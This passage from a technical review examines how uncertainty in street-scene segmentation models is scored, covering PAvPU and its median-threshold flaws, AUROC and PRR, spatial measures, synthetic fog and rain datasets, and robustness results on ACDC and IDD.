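Mukhoti and Gal scored patches of 4 × 4 pixels because uncertainty tends to cover regions of neighbouring pixels, and they expected regions to be more useful to later processing than isolated pixels. They counted a patch as accurate if more than half of its pixels had the right label, and as uncertain if its mean uncertainty exceeded the mean over the validation set. Thin errors can go uncounted under this definition. A vertical pole one pixel wide covers at most 4 of the 16 pixels in a patch, so a model could miss the whole pole without producing an inaccurate patch.

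They compared three versions of DeepLab-v3+, a convolutional network. The ordinary version makes one prediction per image. The other two use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and keep it active after training. Each of these two processes an image several times and averages the probabilities. MC dropout uses a fixed dropout rate, while Concrete dropout learns the rate during training. They measured uncertainty as either the entropy of the averaged probabilities or the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs. Mutual information is high where the runs disagree, and is always zero for a network that makes only one prediction.

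| Network | Uncertainty | p(acc\|cer) | p(unc\|inacc) | PAvPU | Implied share of uncertain patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 38% |
| MC dropout | Entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 | 29% |
| Concrete dropout | Entropy | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 | 26% |
| MC dropout | Mutual information | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 | 20% |
| Concrete dropout | Mutual information | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 | 19% |

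The last column can be calculated from the other three scores if all four come from the same pooled counts. With entropy, the dropout networks caught more of their errors than the ordinary network while marking fewer patches as uncertain, so a more cautious threshold doesn't explain their advantage. Mutual information has the best PAvPU mainly because it marks so few patches as uncertain. With MC dropout, it scored higher on PAvPU than entropy even though it missed 33% of the inaccurate patches and entropy missed 10%.

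These implied shares are only approximate. For Concrete dropout, the same calculation gives 7.8% inaccurate patches under entropy and 9.2% under mutual information, although the predictions are the same. Both figures also exceed 7.1%, the largest share of patches that could be half wrong or worse given the reported pixel accuracy of 96.47%. Perhaps the published scores are averages over images or include unlabelled pixels.

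After temperature scaling, the three networks had nearly the same ECE (0.018, 0.016 and 0.017). This similarity was Mukhoti and Gal's main argument for adding scores of this kind.

### The median as threshold

Landgraf and colleagues score single pixels instead of patches and use each image's median entropy as its threshold. They took this rule from an earlier study by their group, *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (2024). Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, also use a median and attribute it to Mukhoti and Gal, although those two used the mean. Entropy is close to zero on most pixels and high on a few, so the mean can be well above the median.

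With a median threshold and no ties, exactly half the pixels are certain, whatever the model does. Let e be the error rate and write q for p(unc|inacc). Of N pixels, eN are wrong, and (1 − q)eN of those fall in the certain half, which contains N/2 pixels. Therefore

p(acc|cer) = 1 − (1 − q)eN / (N/2) = 1 − 2e(1 − q)

If uncertainty is unrelated to errors, half of them land on each side, so q is 0.5 and p(acc|cer) is 1 − e, the ordinary pixel accuracy. In the worst case, every error is in the certain half (assuming e is below 0.5). Then q is 0, but p(acc|cer) is still 1 − 2e. Here is p(acc|cer) for a few cases:

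| Error rate | p(unc\|inacc) = 0 | 0.5 (uninformative) | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.992 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |

A model with 2% errors and useless uncertainty has a p(acc|cer) of 0.98, and so does a model with 5% errors that marks four in five of them as uncertain. A high p(acc|cer) is therefore not very informative by itself. With the threshold Landgraf and colleagues use, the error rate and p(unc|inacc) determine p(acc|cer), although they argue that the measures they combine are largely orthogonal. The equation is exact for a single image, and for many images of equal size if the counts are pooled. Readers can also use it to check published pairs of scores.

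Tied entropies and unlabelled pixels can both make the median split uneven. Rounding at low numerical precision may give many easy pixels an entropy of exactly zero, and if the median is also zero, the result depends on whether the code treats pixels at the median as certain. For unlabelled pixels, suppose they make up 10% of an image, all in its uncertain half, and the code removes them only after computing the median. Then 500 of every 900 scored pixels are certain, and uninformative uncertainty gives a p(unc|inacc) of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

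A threshold at the median also marks half the image as uncertain, which is a very large area to recheck. At an error rate of 5%, at least 45% of all pixels are correct but uncertain, even if the errors are the most uncertain pixels. A p(unc|inacc) of 0.9 at this threshold is much weaker than it sounds, because it means only that 90% of the errors are in the more uncertain half of the image.

A more serious problem is that the threshold changes with the image. If fog doubles the entropy of every pixel but changes neither the labels nor how the pixels rank by entropy, the median also doubles, the same pixels remain certain, and both scores stay the same. The scores therefore can't show that a whole image has become uncertain. They also can't show that a model is badly overconfident throughout an image. If its errors have an entropy of 0.001 but nearly all the other pixels have even lower entropy,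 p(unc|inacc) is still high.

A fixed threshold such as Mukhoti and Gal's would count most pixels in a sufficiently foggy image as uncertain. But the share of uncertain pixels also differs between models, so a fair comparison has to report it too.

### Temperature scaling and the order of pixels

The median threshold uses only the order of pixels within an image, so a correction that preserves this order can't change either score. Temperature scaling preserves it when there are two classes. Confidence and entropy then depend only on the absolute difference between the two logits, and entropy falls as this difference grows. Dividing all logits by the same temperature scales every difference by the same factor, so the pixels stay in the same order.

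For example, three pixels with logit differences of 4, 2 and 1 have confidences of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62, and the third pixel is still the most uncertain. If the model was overconfident, this may greatly improve its ECE. The mask, p(acc|cer) and p(unc|inacc) don't change, even if each image has its own temperature.

With three or more classes, the order can change. Here are two pixels whose entropies swap places:

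| Logits | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5.8, 0 | 0.698 | 0.793 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.666 | 0.975 |

At the first pixel, two classes are almost equally likely and the third has almost no probability, so the entropy starts near log 2, or 0.69, and rises slowly as the temperature increases. At the second pixel, a higher temperature moves probability from the most likely class to the other two.

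The available evidence suggests this matters little on real images. De Jorge and colleagues applied a single temperature, fitted on Cityscapes, to several networks and found no significant improvement in how well confidence ranked the errors, on familiar or unfamiliar street scenes. They ranked pixels by confidence instead of entropy, so this isn't quite the same test. Still, a low ECE after temperature scaling is no reason to expect the model's uncertainty to identify its errors any better than before.

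### Agreement by chance

Ma and colleagues make three criticisms of PAvPU. The first is that accuracy considers only the top class, whereas entropy depends on all the class probabilities, so accuracy is not the right ground truth for entropy. They suggest also looking at top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the k most probable. This criticism seems the least important of the three, since a driving system acts on the predicted label and its uncertainty estimate mainly needs to indicate whether that label is wrong.

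Class imbalance is a bigger concern. Uncertainty is typically much lower on roads than on pedestrians, so a single threshold marks most road patches as certain and most pedestrian patches as uncertain. Accurate road patches and inaccurate pedestrian patches then usually raise PAvPU, while accurate pedestrian patches usually lower it. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score for each class.

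Their remaining objection is that PAvPU depends on accuracy and includes agreement by chance. In the table at the start of this section, 95% of pixels are accurate and 80% are certain. If certainty were random, the expected PAvPU would be 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.77. The model's 0.83 is only 0.06 higher. Their replacement, PAvPU Surplus, divides this difference by the standard deviation of accuracy, √(e(1 − e)), so uninformative uncertainty scores zero. The example scores 0.06 / 0.218, or 0.28.

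They tested it on Cityscapes with eight networks, using dropout, 20 runs per image and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The clearest result came from patches on the edges of objects, which contain several classes. For APCNet and DeepLabV3+, these patches had a PAvPU of about 0.85, higher than for any single class, but a Surplus of −0.004 and −0.008. A PAvPU of 0.85 can therefore occur even when uncertainty has almost no relation to errors. With larger patches, the Surplus at edges was 0.03 and 0.07, which is still low.

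The evidence for ranking models by Surplus is less convincing. The three networks with the highest mIoU had the three lowest values, and the network with the lowest mIoU had the highest. Ma and colleagues conclude that small models tend to do better on uncertainty and large ones on accuracy. But the formula itself could produce this pattern. With a median threshold, the definition reduces to

Surplus = (2q − 1) · √(e / (1 − e))

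where q is again p(unc|inacc). At an error rate of 5%, even perfect separation can't score more than 0.23, while at 10% the limit is 0.33. Of two models that catch the same share of their errors, the one with more errors gets the higher Surplus. The correction for chance works, but the dependence on accuracy remains, with its direction reversed.

This explanation may be incomplete, because the published numbers don't quite fit a strict median. With a strict median, PAvPU could be at most 0.5 + e, where e is the error rate, so the highest reported value, 0.73, would require an error rate of at least 23%. The overall figures may be averages over classes, which would give rare and difficult classes a lot of weight.

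Small gaps in the class results are also easy to overread. Ma and colleagues point out that APCNet does better than DeepLabV3+ on people, despite its lower mIoU. Its PAvPU is higher (0.807 against 0.785), but its Surplus is nearly the same (0.418 against 0.414). On riders, DeepLabV3+ is well ahead, with a Surplus of 0.328 against 0.179.

### Measures without a threshold

Singh and Principe (2022), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, avoided choosing a single threshold by averaging each of the three scores over thresholds from the lowest to the highest uncertainty value. They tested four networks on Cityscapes and CamVid, another street-scene dataset. Their method, which estimates how sparse the training data are around a pixel's features, had the best average p(unc|inacc) in seven of the eight cases. MC dropout did worse than plain softmax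 uncertainty in five of the eight, which contradicts Mukhoti and Gal's result.

This average mostly reflects how the uncertainties are scaled. If an error has an uncertainty of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it counts as uncertain for half of the thresholds. Averaged over all thresholds, p(unc|inacc) is therefore the mean rescaled uncertainty of the errors, without the correct pixels. Squaring every uncertainty value would lower the average without changing the order of the pixels, and a few extreme values would stretch the scale and lower a method's score. The comparison between methods with such different units is therefore hard to interpret.

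Measures that use only the ranking of pixels by uncertainty don't have this problem. The best known is AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. With errors as the positive class, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pixel is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Uninformative uncertainty gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

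The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) describes one point on that curve. It is the share of correct pixels flagged as uncertain when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the errors. Lower is better, and uninformative uncertainty gives 0.95. The value depends on which class counts as positive. If correct pixels are the positives, FPR95 is instead the share of errors accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct pixels. AUROC is the same either way, provided the ranking is also reversed.

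Neither measure changes with the error rate if the uncertainty distributions for wrong and correct pixels each stay the same. This is useful for comparing models, but the measures don't show how many of the flagged pixels are correct. For example, at an FPR95 of 0.20 on 10,000 pixels with 500 errors, the system flags 475 errors and 1,900 correct pixels, so 20% of the flagged pixels are errors. With 100 errors, it flags 95 errors and 1,980 correct pixels, so only 4.6% are errors.

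AUPR for errors is the area under the precision-recall curve with wrong pixels as positives. Precision is the share of pixels flagged as uncertain that are wrong, and recall, or p(unc|inacc), is the share of wrong pixels that are flagged. Uninformative uncertainty gives an AUPR equal to the error rate, so an AUPR of 0.40 is impressive for a model with 2% errors but mediocre for one with 30%. Some papers instead treat correct pixels as positives, in which case any accurate model scores close to 1.

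De Jorge and colleagues start from a rejection curve. They discard the least confident pixels first and plot the accuracy of what remains. An accurate model has an advantage here because its curve starts higher. The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, corrects for this by comparing the area under the curve with two references:

PRR = (area for the model − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

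A random order gives 0 and a perfect one gives 1, which they report as 100%.

PRR is closely related to AUROC. Suppose a person corrects every rejected pixel, and the curve shows the remaining errors as a share of all pixels. A random order then has an area of e/2, and a perfect order has e²/2. If m is the average position of the wrong pixels in the rejection queue, from 0 at the front to 1 at the back, the model's area is em. Because lower areas are now better, both differences in the ratio change sign, which cancels out:

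PRR = (e/2 − em) / (e/2 − e²/2) = (1 − 2m) / (1 − e)

On average, a wrong pixel has half of the other errors ahead of it in the queue, plus a share 1 − AUROC of the correct pixels. So m = e/2 + (1 − e)(1 − AUROC), and substituting this gives

PRR = 2 · AUROC − 1

In this version, reporting both numbers adds no information. If the curve instead shows the accuracy of the remaining pixels, high-confidence errors count for more because they are still included when few pixels are left. The two measures can then rank models differently.

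| Measure | Value if uncertainty is uninformative | Dependence on error rate e |
|---|---|---|
| p(unc\|inacc) at the median | 0.5 | slight, because errors shift the median |
| p(acc\|cer) at the median | 1 − e | strong, never below 1 − 2e |
| PAvPU at the median | 0.5 | always between 0.5 − e and 0.5 + e |
| PAvPU Surplus at the median | 0 | maximum is √(e / (1 − e)) |
| AUROC | 0.5 | none |
| FPR95 | 0.95 | none |
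| AUPR for errors | e | strong |
| PRR | 0 | none or slight, depending on the curve |

For comparing models, AUROC or PRR is a better default than any of the four-cell scores, ideally reported with AUPR and the error rate. Some dependence on accuracy is unavoidable because two models make different mistakes. If the more accurate model has eliminated the obvious errors, its remaining errors may be harder to detect, and its AUROC can fall even though its uncertainty estimates have not got worse. This may partly explain why, on Cityscapes, de Jorge and colleagues found a higher PRR for older ResNet-based networks than for more recent architectures. Within a single family of networks, those with a higher mIoU also tended to have a higher PRR.

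(De Jorge and colleagues also report an AUROC, but it measures how well average confidence separates whole images of one dataset from those of another. It isn't comparable with an AUROC for wrong pixels.)

If we rank the pixels of all images together, an image with high uncertainty and many errors raises AUROC. Ranking pixels within each image removes that effect, as the median threshold does.

### Where the uncertainty lies

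All of these measures ignore position. Shuffling an image's pixels together with their uncertainty values would leave every pixel-level score unchanged. A missed pedestrian of 500 pixels therefore counts as much as 500 scattered errors along kerbs and rooflines.

Zeevi and colleagues proposed two spatial measures besides the boundary-aware ECE. Boundary uncertainty concentration (BUC) is the mean uncertainty near the predicted boundary, divided by the sum of that mean and the mean uncertainty elsewhere. The spatially-aware calibration error, SPACE, blurs the uncertainty map and the error map, then averages the absolute difference between them. Because of the blurring, uncertainty a few pixels away from an error can still improve the model's score.

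These are the results for the other measures in their comparison of boundary-concentrated and diffuse uncertainty maps.

| Measure | Preferred the concentrated map |
|---|---|
| SPACE | 95.8% |
| BUC | 91.7% |
| AUPR | 75.0% |
| AUROC | 72.9% |
| PAvPU, patch size 5 | 68.8% |
| PAvPU, patch size 11 | 33.3% |
| Correct-certain ratio | 31.3% |
| Uncertain-incorrect ratio | 31.3% |

The last two appear to be p(acc|cer) and p(unc|inacc) under other names, and they did worse than a coin toss. PAvPU reversed its preference when the patches became larger. (All the percentages fit 48 comparisons, although the paper mentions 36 cases.)

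Their assumption that the concentrated map is better favours measures that reward concentration. BUC doesn't use the correct mask, so a map with high uncertainty along every predicted edge scores well even if all the errors are in the middle of an organ. SPACE does use the errors, but it also depends on the overall level of uncertainty. In the earlier example of 1,000 pixels with 50 errors, a map that is zero everywhere has a SPACE of 0.05. A map with 1 on every error and 0.1 on every correct pixel separates them perfectly, but has a worse SPACE of 0.095. Part of the preference for the concentrated map may therefore reflect lower overall uncertainty.

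In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) study how to turn an uncertainty map into one number for the whole image. That number could trigger a review of the image or a warning that it is unlike the training data. It could also supply information that a median threshold leaves out. The usual choice is the average over all pixels, but this gives the same result for an image with an uncertainty of 0.05 everywhere and one with an uncertainty of 1 in a compact block covering 5% of its area and 0 elsewhere. The second image might contain an object the model has never seen.

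Common alternatives also have faults. The average of all values above a fixed threshold can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.5, pixels at 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.9, but if the second rises to 0.6, the score drops to 0.75. Averaging only the most uncertain pixels, such as the top 10%, avoids this, but cropping away easy background raises the score. Sliding a window over the image and taking the highest window average does respond to compact regions, but it requires choosing a window size.

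Guarino and colleagues add measures of spatial structure, such as the share of total uncertainty that lies in clusters or along edges. They compare the strategies on ten datasets from medicine, microscopy, agriculture and street scenes, mostly using MC dropout. Strategies that used spatial structure were better at detecting both unfamiliar images and poor segmentations, and the plain average was not the best choice. The reason is illustrated by the street scenes, where a network trained on video-game footage had high uncertainty on familiar images, but only in a few areas, such as the front of the car carrying the camera. On real Cityscapes images the uncertainty was more spread out, and the share along edges separated the two sets well.

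No single strategy was best on every dataset, so Guarino and colleagues also combine several. They fit a probability distribution to the scores of familiar images and treat a new image as suspect if its scores are improbable under that distribution. This combination performed robustly across the datasets. It needs no examples of failures, but fitting the distribution requires a separate set of familiar images.

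## Testing under changed weather, places and objects

Most of the results so far come from images much like the training images. A car also encounters fog, darkness, foreign streets and objects its model has no class for. Researchers test models under such changes in three ways, and the scores mean something different in each.

One way to test a model under changed conditions is to alter labelled images, for example by adding artificial fog. The scene and the correct mask stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the alteration. Another way is to photograph and annotate new scenes with the same classes, in other weather or another country. These images are more realistic, but the camera, the streets and the mix of objects change along with the weather. Both kinds are out-of-domain, meaning that the model was trained on their classes but not on their conditions.

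Unknown objects, whose class is absent from training, need a separate test. A model trained on Cityscapes has no correct label for an autorickshaw, so its accuracy on autorickshaws is necessarily zero and the test can only measure whether its uncertainty rises.

### Artificial fog

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made Foggy Cityscapes by blending each pixel of a clear photograph with the colour of fog:

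I = R · t + L · (1 − t), where t = exp(−β · ℓ)

R is the pixel's original colour, L is the colour of the fog (one value for the whole image), and ℓ is the distance to the object in metres. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the thickness of the fog. For example, suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fog has a brightness of 0.9, and β = 0.02. At 10 metres the car appears in the image with a brightness of 0.33. At 50 metres it appears with a brightness of 0.64 and is much harder to tell from the fog.

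Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or about 3/β. By definition, fog means a visibility below one kilometre. Foggy Cityscapes comes in five thicknesses:

| β | Visibility | Light left at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 5% |

The formula needs a distance for every pixel, but Cityscapes has only rough estimates from its stereo camera, with large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each image into small patches of similar colour, fitted a plane to each patch that had enough valid distances, and copied those planes to similar patches nearby. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) links the remaining visible artifacts in Foggy Cityscapes to inaccurate depth. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports that surface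 textures appeared in the fog. It introduces a cleaner version, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, which uses the semantic labels to keep the edges of objects sharp.

Fog added to a sunny photograph also looks wrong, because the sharp shadows remain. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore made a refined set of only overcast scenes in which the pixel that supplied the fog colour was sky. Of the 500 validation scenes, 52 met both conditions.

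### Artificial rain

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-attentional Features for Single-image Rain Removal*, built Rainy Cityscapes to train networks that remove rain from photographs. Their formula adds a layer of streaks, S, and a layer of fog, F, to the clear image I:

O = I · (1 − S − F) + S + L · F

The fog layer is 1 − exp(−β · d), where d is the distance, so it works as in Foggy Cityscapes. The streak layer is a pattern of rain streaks multiplied by exp(−α · max(d₁, d)). Streaks keep their full strength up to the distance d₁, which is proportional to the raindrop radius, and fade beyond it. Hu and colleagues use three combinations of α, β and radius. Landgraf and colleagues number them from weakest to strongest:

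| Setting | α | β | Radius | Streak factor at 100 m | Fog layer at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy₁ | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Rainy₂ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Rainy₃ | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

A larger α makes the streaks fade faster, so the "strongest" setting has the weakest streaks in the distance, although those close to the car can be slightly stronger. The fog clearly increases with α. A drop in accuracy from Rainy₁ to Rainy₃ is therefore mostly evidence about fog rather than rain.

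People rated the realism of images from 1 to 10. Rainy Cityscapes averaged 6.4, compared with 8.9 for real photographs of rain and at most 3.7 for three older synthetic datasets. Hu and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. It treats rain and fog as independent, although real fog depends on how hard it rains, and it leaves out exposure time and the car's motion, which blurs the rain streaks.

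### How many scenes are behind a score

The Rainy Cityscapes test set has 1,188 images but only 33 scenes, each in 36 versions. Hu and colleagues chose the scenes from the Cityscapes validation set for their overcast skies and plausible depth. Treating all 1,188 images as separate observations would make error bars far too narrow. Resampling the 33 scenes, each with all its versions, would give more realistic ones.

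Testing on so few scenes also makes mIoU erratic. If only one of the 33 scenes contains a train and the model misses it, mIoU can fall by 1/19, or about five points.

Comparing a model's score on foggy scenes with its ordinary Cityscapes score mixes the effect of the fog with the effect of the choice of scenes. Suppose a model has an mIoU of 0.80 on the 500 clear validation images, 0.74 on the 52 refined scenes without fog, and 0.68 on the same 52 scenes with fog. Half of the 0.12 drop then comes from the choice of scenes.

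The remedy is to score the model on the clear originals of the altered scenes as well. Sakaridis and colleagues did this in 2017, testing a convolutional network called Dilation10 on the 52 scenes in clear weather and at all five thicknesses of fog. Its mIoU dropped quickly as the fog thickened. Versions they had fine-tuned on one thickness of fog kept a fairly stable mIoU up to that thickness and got worse beyond it.

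Landgraf and colleagues use both datasets to compare UniMatchV2 with supervised training. They instead subtract the ordinary Cityscapes scores from those on the altered sets, and they don't state how many scenes the altered sets contain. In the strongest rain setting, p(unc|inacc) was, oddly, higher than on ordinary Cityscapes in 18 of 20 comparisons. Bad weather may have made errors easier to flag, but a different selection of scenes could produce the same increase.

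Synthetic fog has some value for predicting how models behave in real fog. Dilation10 had an mIoU of 34.9% on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs, and fine-tuning on 498 artificially foggy images raised it to 37.8%. This small gain depended on how the model was trained, since the same fine-tuning with a constant learning rate gave 34.4%, slightly worse than no fine-tuning.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

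The usual test for real weather is the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. To build it, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021, *ACDC*) drove around Switzerland for several days and kept only stretches with intense fog, darkness, rain or snow. The dataset has 4,006 annotated images, about a thousand per condition. It includes 406 images for validation and 2,000 for testing, with the test annotations withheld. It uses the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a model trained on one dataset can run on the other without changes.

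The ACDC dataset pairs images taken in adverse conditions with images from a second drive along the same route in clear daytime weather, matched by GPS. Annotation took 3.3 hours per image, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the image taken in adverse conditions. They then used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in regions they had left blank and correct mistakes. A separate mask records every pixel whose label changed between the two stages. Researchers can use it to check whether a model has low confidence where people couldn't tell what they were looking at, which the ACDC paper scores with an uncertainty-aware version of IoU.

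A drop in performance from Cityscapes to ACDC reflects changes in country and camera as well as weather. The camera's position also varied within ACDC: it was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night. ACDC's clear photographs of the same places only partly solve this, because cars and pedestrians have moved and the adverse image's labels fit only the static parts of the scene.

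### Another country

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,004 images from 182 drives in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore. The roads often have no clear edge, only mud or earth that a car could partly drive on. Motorcycles are more common than in Cityscapes and often carry several people, vehicles are more worn, and dust and smog affect the light. It also has classes that Cityscapes lacks, including autorickshaws, billboards, animals and ground beside the road that is drivable but unsafe. Models trained on Cityscapes often label such ground as road.

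Varma and colleagues trained the same network on each dataset and compared it on 16 shared classes:

| Training data | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on IDD |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76% | 34% |
| IDD | 49% | 70% |

IDD is somewhat harder than Cityscapes, since the network trained and tested on IDD reached 70%, against 76% for the one trained and tested on Cityscapes. But most of the Cityscapes network's fall from 76% to 34% on IDD must come from differences between the two places. Training on Indian roads transferred better to German roads than the reverse, possibly because IDD has more variety and more images.

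### Seventeen points that Cityscapes did not predict

De Jorge and colleagues combined these datasets in 2023 to test whether newer segmentation models were more reliable than older ones. The newer models are now several years old, so the results are best read as history. These models included three transformer networks (SETR, Segmenter and six sizes of SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. The baselines were older ResNet networks of three sizes, each tested with two common decoders.

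Each model was trained only on Cityscapes, using its original recipe. De Jorge and colleagues split the Cityscapes validation cities into one set for fitting calibrators and another for testing, then tested the same networks on IDD and ACDC without further training. Besides mIoU and ECE, they measured PRR, which describes how well confidence ranks the errors, and AUROC for distinguishing whole images that are unfamiliar from those that are familiar.

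These are absolute values for some of their networks, before any calibration:

| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, IDD | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76.4% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.195 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6% | 65.7% | 60.6% | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.201 |
| Segmenter | 76.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.186 |
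| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9% | 62.5% | 59.4% | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.214 |

Segmenter and the ResNet are practically tied on Cityscapes, but Segmenter is almost 16 points ahead on ACDC. Its largest lead there is nearly 17 points, over a ResNet-50 with more pre-training data. Cityscapes scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Segmenter also does slightly better on ACDC than on IDD, although de Jorge and colleagues rank ACDC as the more severe shift. They based that ranking on how much the ResNet baselines' scores dropped, and it evidently doesn't hold for every network.

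Calibration has not improved in the same way. On ACDC, all four networks have an ECE of about 0.2, regardless of their age or accuracy. For a network that is overconfident in every bin, this means its average confidence is about 20 percentage points above its accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues tested whether the amount of pre-training data or the length of training could explain their findings. Both made little difference compared with the choice of architecture.

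### Two times, three times, forty times

In the study's best-known result, the mIoU error (100% minus mIoU) roughly doubled from Cityscapes to ACDC for recent models and roughly tripled for the ResNet baselines, while calibration error grew by a factor of about 40 for all of them.

These factors don't compare each network with its own starting point. De Jorge and colleagues divided every mIoU error by that of the most accurate network on Cityscapes, and every ECE by that of the best-calibrated one. The table makes it possible to compute the other kind of factor:

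| Network | mIoU error, growth from own start | Points of mIoU lost | ECE, growth from own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 2.2× | 28.9 | 29× |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.1× | 21.0 | 25× |
| Segmenter | 1.5× | 13.0 | 22× |
| SegFormer-B5 | 2.1× | 21.5 | 11× |

Measured this way, the ResNet's error grows only slightly more than ConvNeXt's. The ResNet's "3 times" is partly due to its higher initial error on Cityscapes. The newer networks still lose fewer points of mIoU, which supports the conclusion that they are more robust, but the contrast between 2 and 3 times exaggerates the difference.

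The factor of 40 is even less informative about how bad the calibration is. An ECE of 0.2 is alarming whether it is 40 times 0.005 or 10 times 0.02, because the user of the car faces the same error in both cases. For example, halving SegFormer-B5's training iterations lowered its ECE on Cityscapes from 0.019 to 0.011 but left its ECE on ACDC at 0.21. The version with better calibration on Cityscapes therefore has the worse growth factor, 20 instead of 11.

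### Why one temperature was not enough

Temperature scaling, fitted on Cityscapes, lowered ECE for every family of networks, but on IDD and especially ACDC the improvement was small compared with the remaining error. To see why, suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.97 on clear images and is right 96% of the time. A temperature of 1.09 corrects this. In snow, the same model has a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 75% of the time. The fitted temperature lowers its confidence only to 0.94, and lowering it to 0.75 would take a temperature of about 2.7. No one could have worked out that temperature from the clear images, because the model makes few mistakes on them.

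De Jorge and colleagues tried two methods that adapt the temperature to the content of the image. One sorts the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. This worked well when the calibration images came from all three datasets. It helped little with Cityscapes images alone, because the nearest cluster to a night scene was still a cluster of daytime streets. Changing the colours and brightness of the calibration images didn't reliably help either.

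Local temperature scaling, which sets a temperature for each pixel, did much better on unfamiliar images. It clearly reduced ECE on ACDC even when it was fitted on Cityscapes alone. For some models it did better than a single temperature fitted on ACDC images, even though such images wouldn't be available in advance for unforeseen conditions. The method uses both the photograph and the logits, and the photograph mattered more on ACDC. That makes sense if haze or darkness is visible in the image before it affects the logits.

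On familiar images, local scaling calibrated less well than an ordinary single temperature, which gave the lowest ECE. Training the local calibrator on all three datasets improved calibration on IDD and ACDC further but made it worse on Cityscapes. The best calibrator therefore depends on where the car will drive, and comparing calibrators only on clear images can lead to the wrong choice.

### Error detection changes its ranking

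The older ResNet networks had led in PRR, but on ACDC the recent networks had both higher PRR and higher mIoU. Among the ResNets, those with higher mIoU on ACDC had lower PRR.

De Jorge and colleagues don't establish a cause. One plausible explanation is that the networks make different kinds of errors. On familiar images, many mistakes lie along the edges of objects, where confidence tends to be low. In bad weather, an older network also mislabels large areas. The ACDC paper reports that a DeepLab network trained on Cityscapes had an IoU of only 44% for sky and 51% for buildings, while the network of Varma and colleagues reached 94% and 92% for these classes on Cityscapes. An older network may be quite confident inside such a mislabeled area, which would make its ranking much worse. A newer network that labels the area correctly would be left with errors mostly along edges.

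Mask2Former is an exception to this pattern. It predicts a set of object masks instead of separate logits for each pixel, so de Jorge and colleagues examined it apart from the other models. It had the highest mIoU on all three datasets. It ranked its errors very well on Cityscapes but markedly worse than other models did on ACDC, so robust accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are easy to find.

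Local temperature scaling also sharply improved PRR on ACDC. It sets a separate temperature for each pixel, so unlike a single temperature, it can rank doubtful regions first for rejection.

The trend reversed for detecting whole unfamiliar images, where the networks with the highest mIoU tended to do worst and the small ResNet-18 did best. The AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the network was typically more confident on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. De Jorge and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and detection. Part of it may be harmless, though, since a network that labels a foggy street correctly has less reason to lower its confidence. The test doesn't separate this justified confidence from overconfidence, so its results are best read alongside ECE. Clustering and local scaling both improved detection, because unfamiliar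 images tended to receive higher temperatures.

### Objects without a class

In all these tests on IDD, de Jorge and colleagues scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes and ignored everything else. Labelling an autorickshaw as a car with a confidence of 0.99 therefore doesn't worsen a network's mIoU or ECE. The IDD scores measure how well a model handles Indian roads, but they exclude the objects that most distinguish those roads from German ones.

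A separate experiment treated pixels from some of the ignored classes (autorickshaws, billboards, guard rails and bridges) as unknown and all pixels from the 19 classes as known, then measured how well confidence separated the two groups. The AUROC was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for all networks, with Mask2Former the best. This is better than chance but far too weak for an alarm. The networks also differed much less than they did on whole images, so a network that detects unfamiliar scenes well may not be as good at detecting unfamiliar objects.

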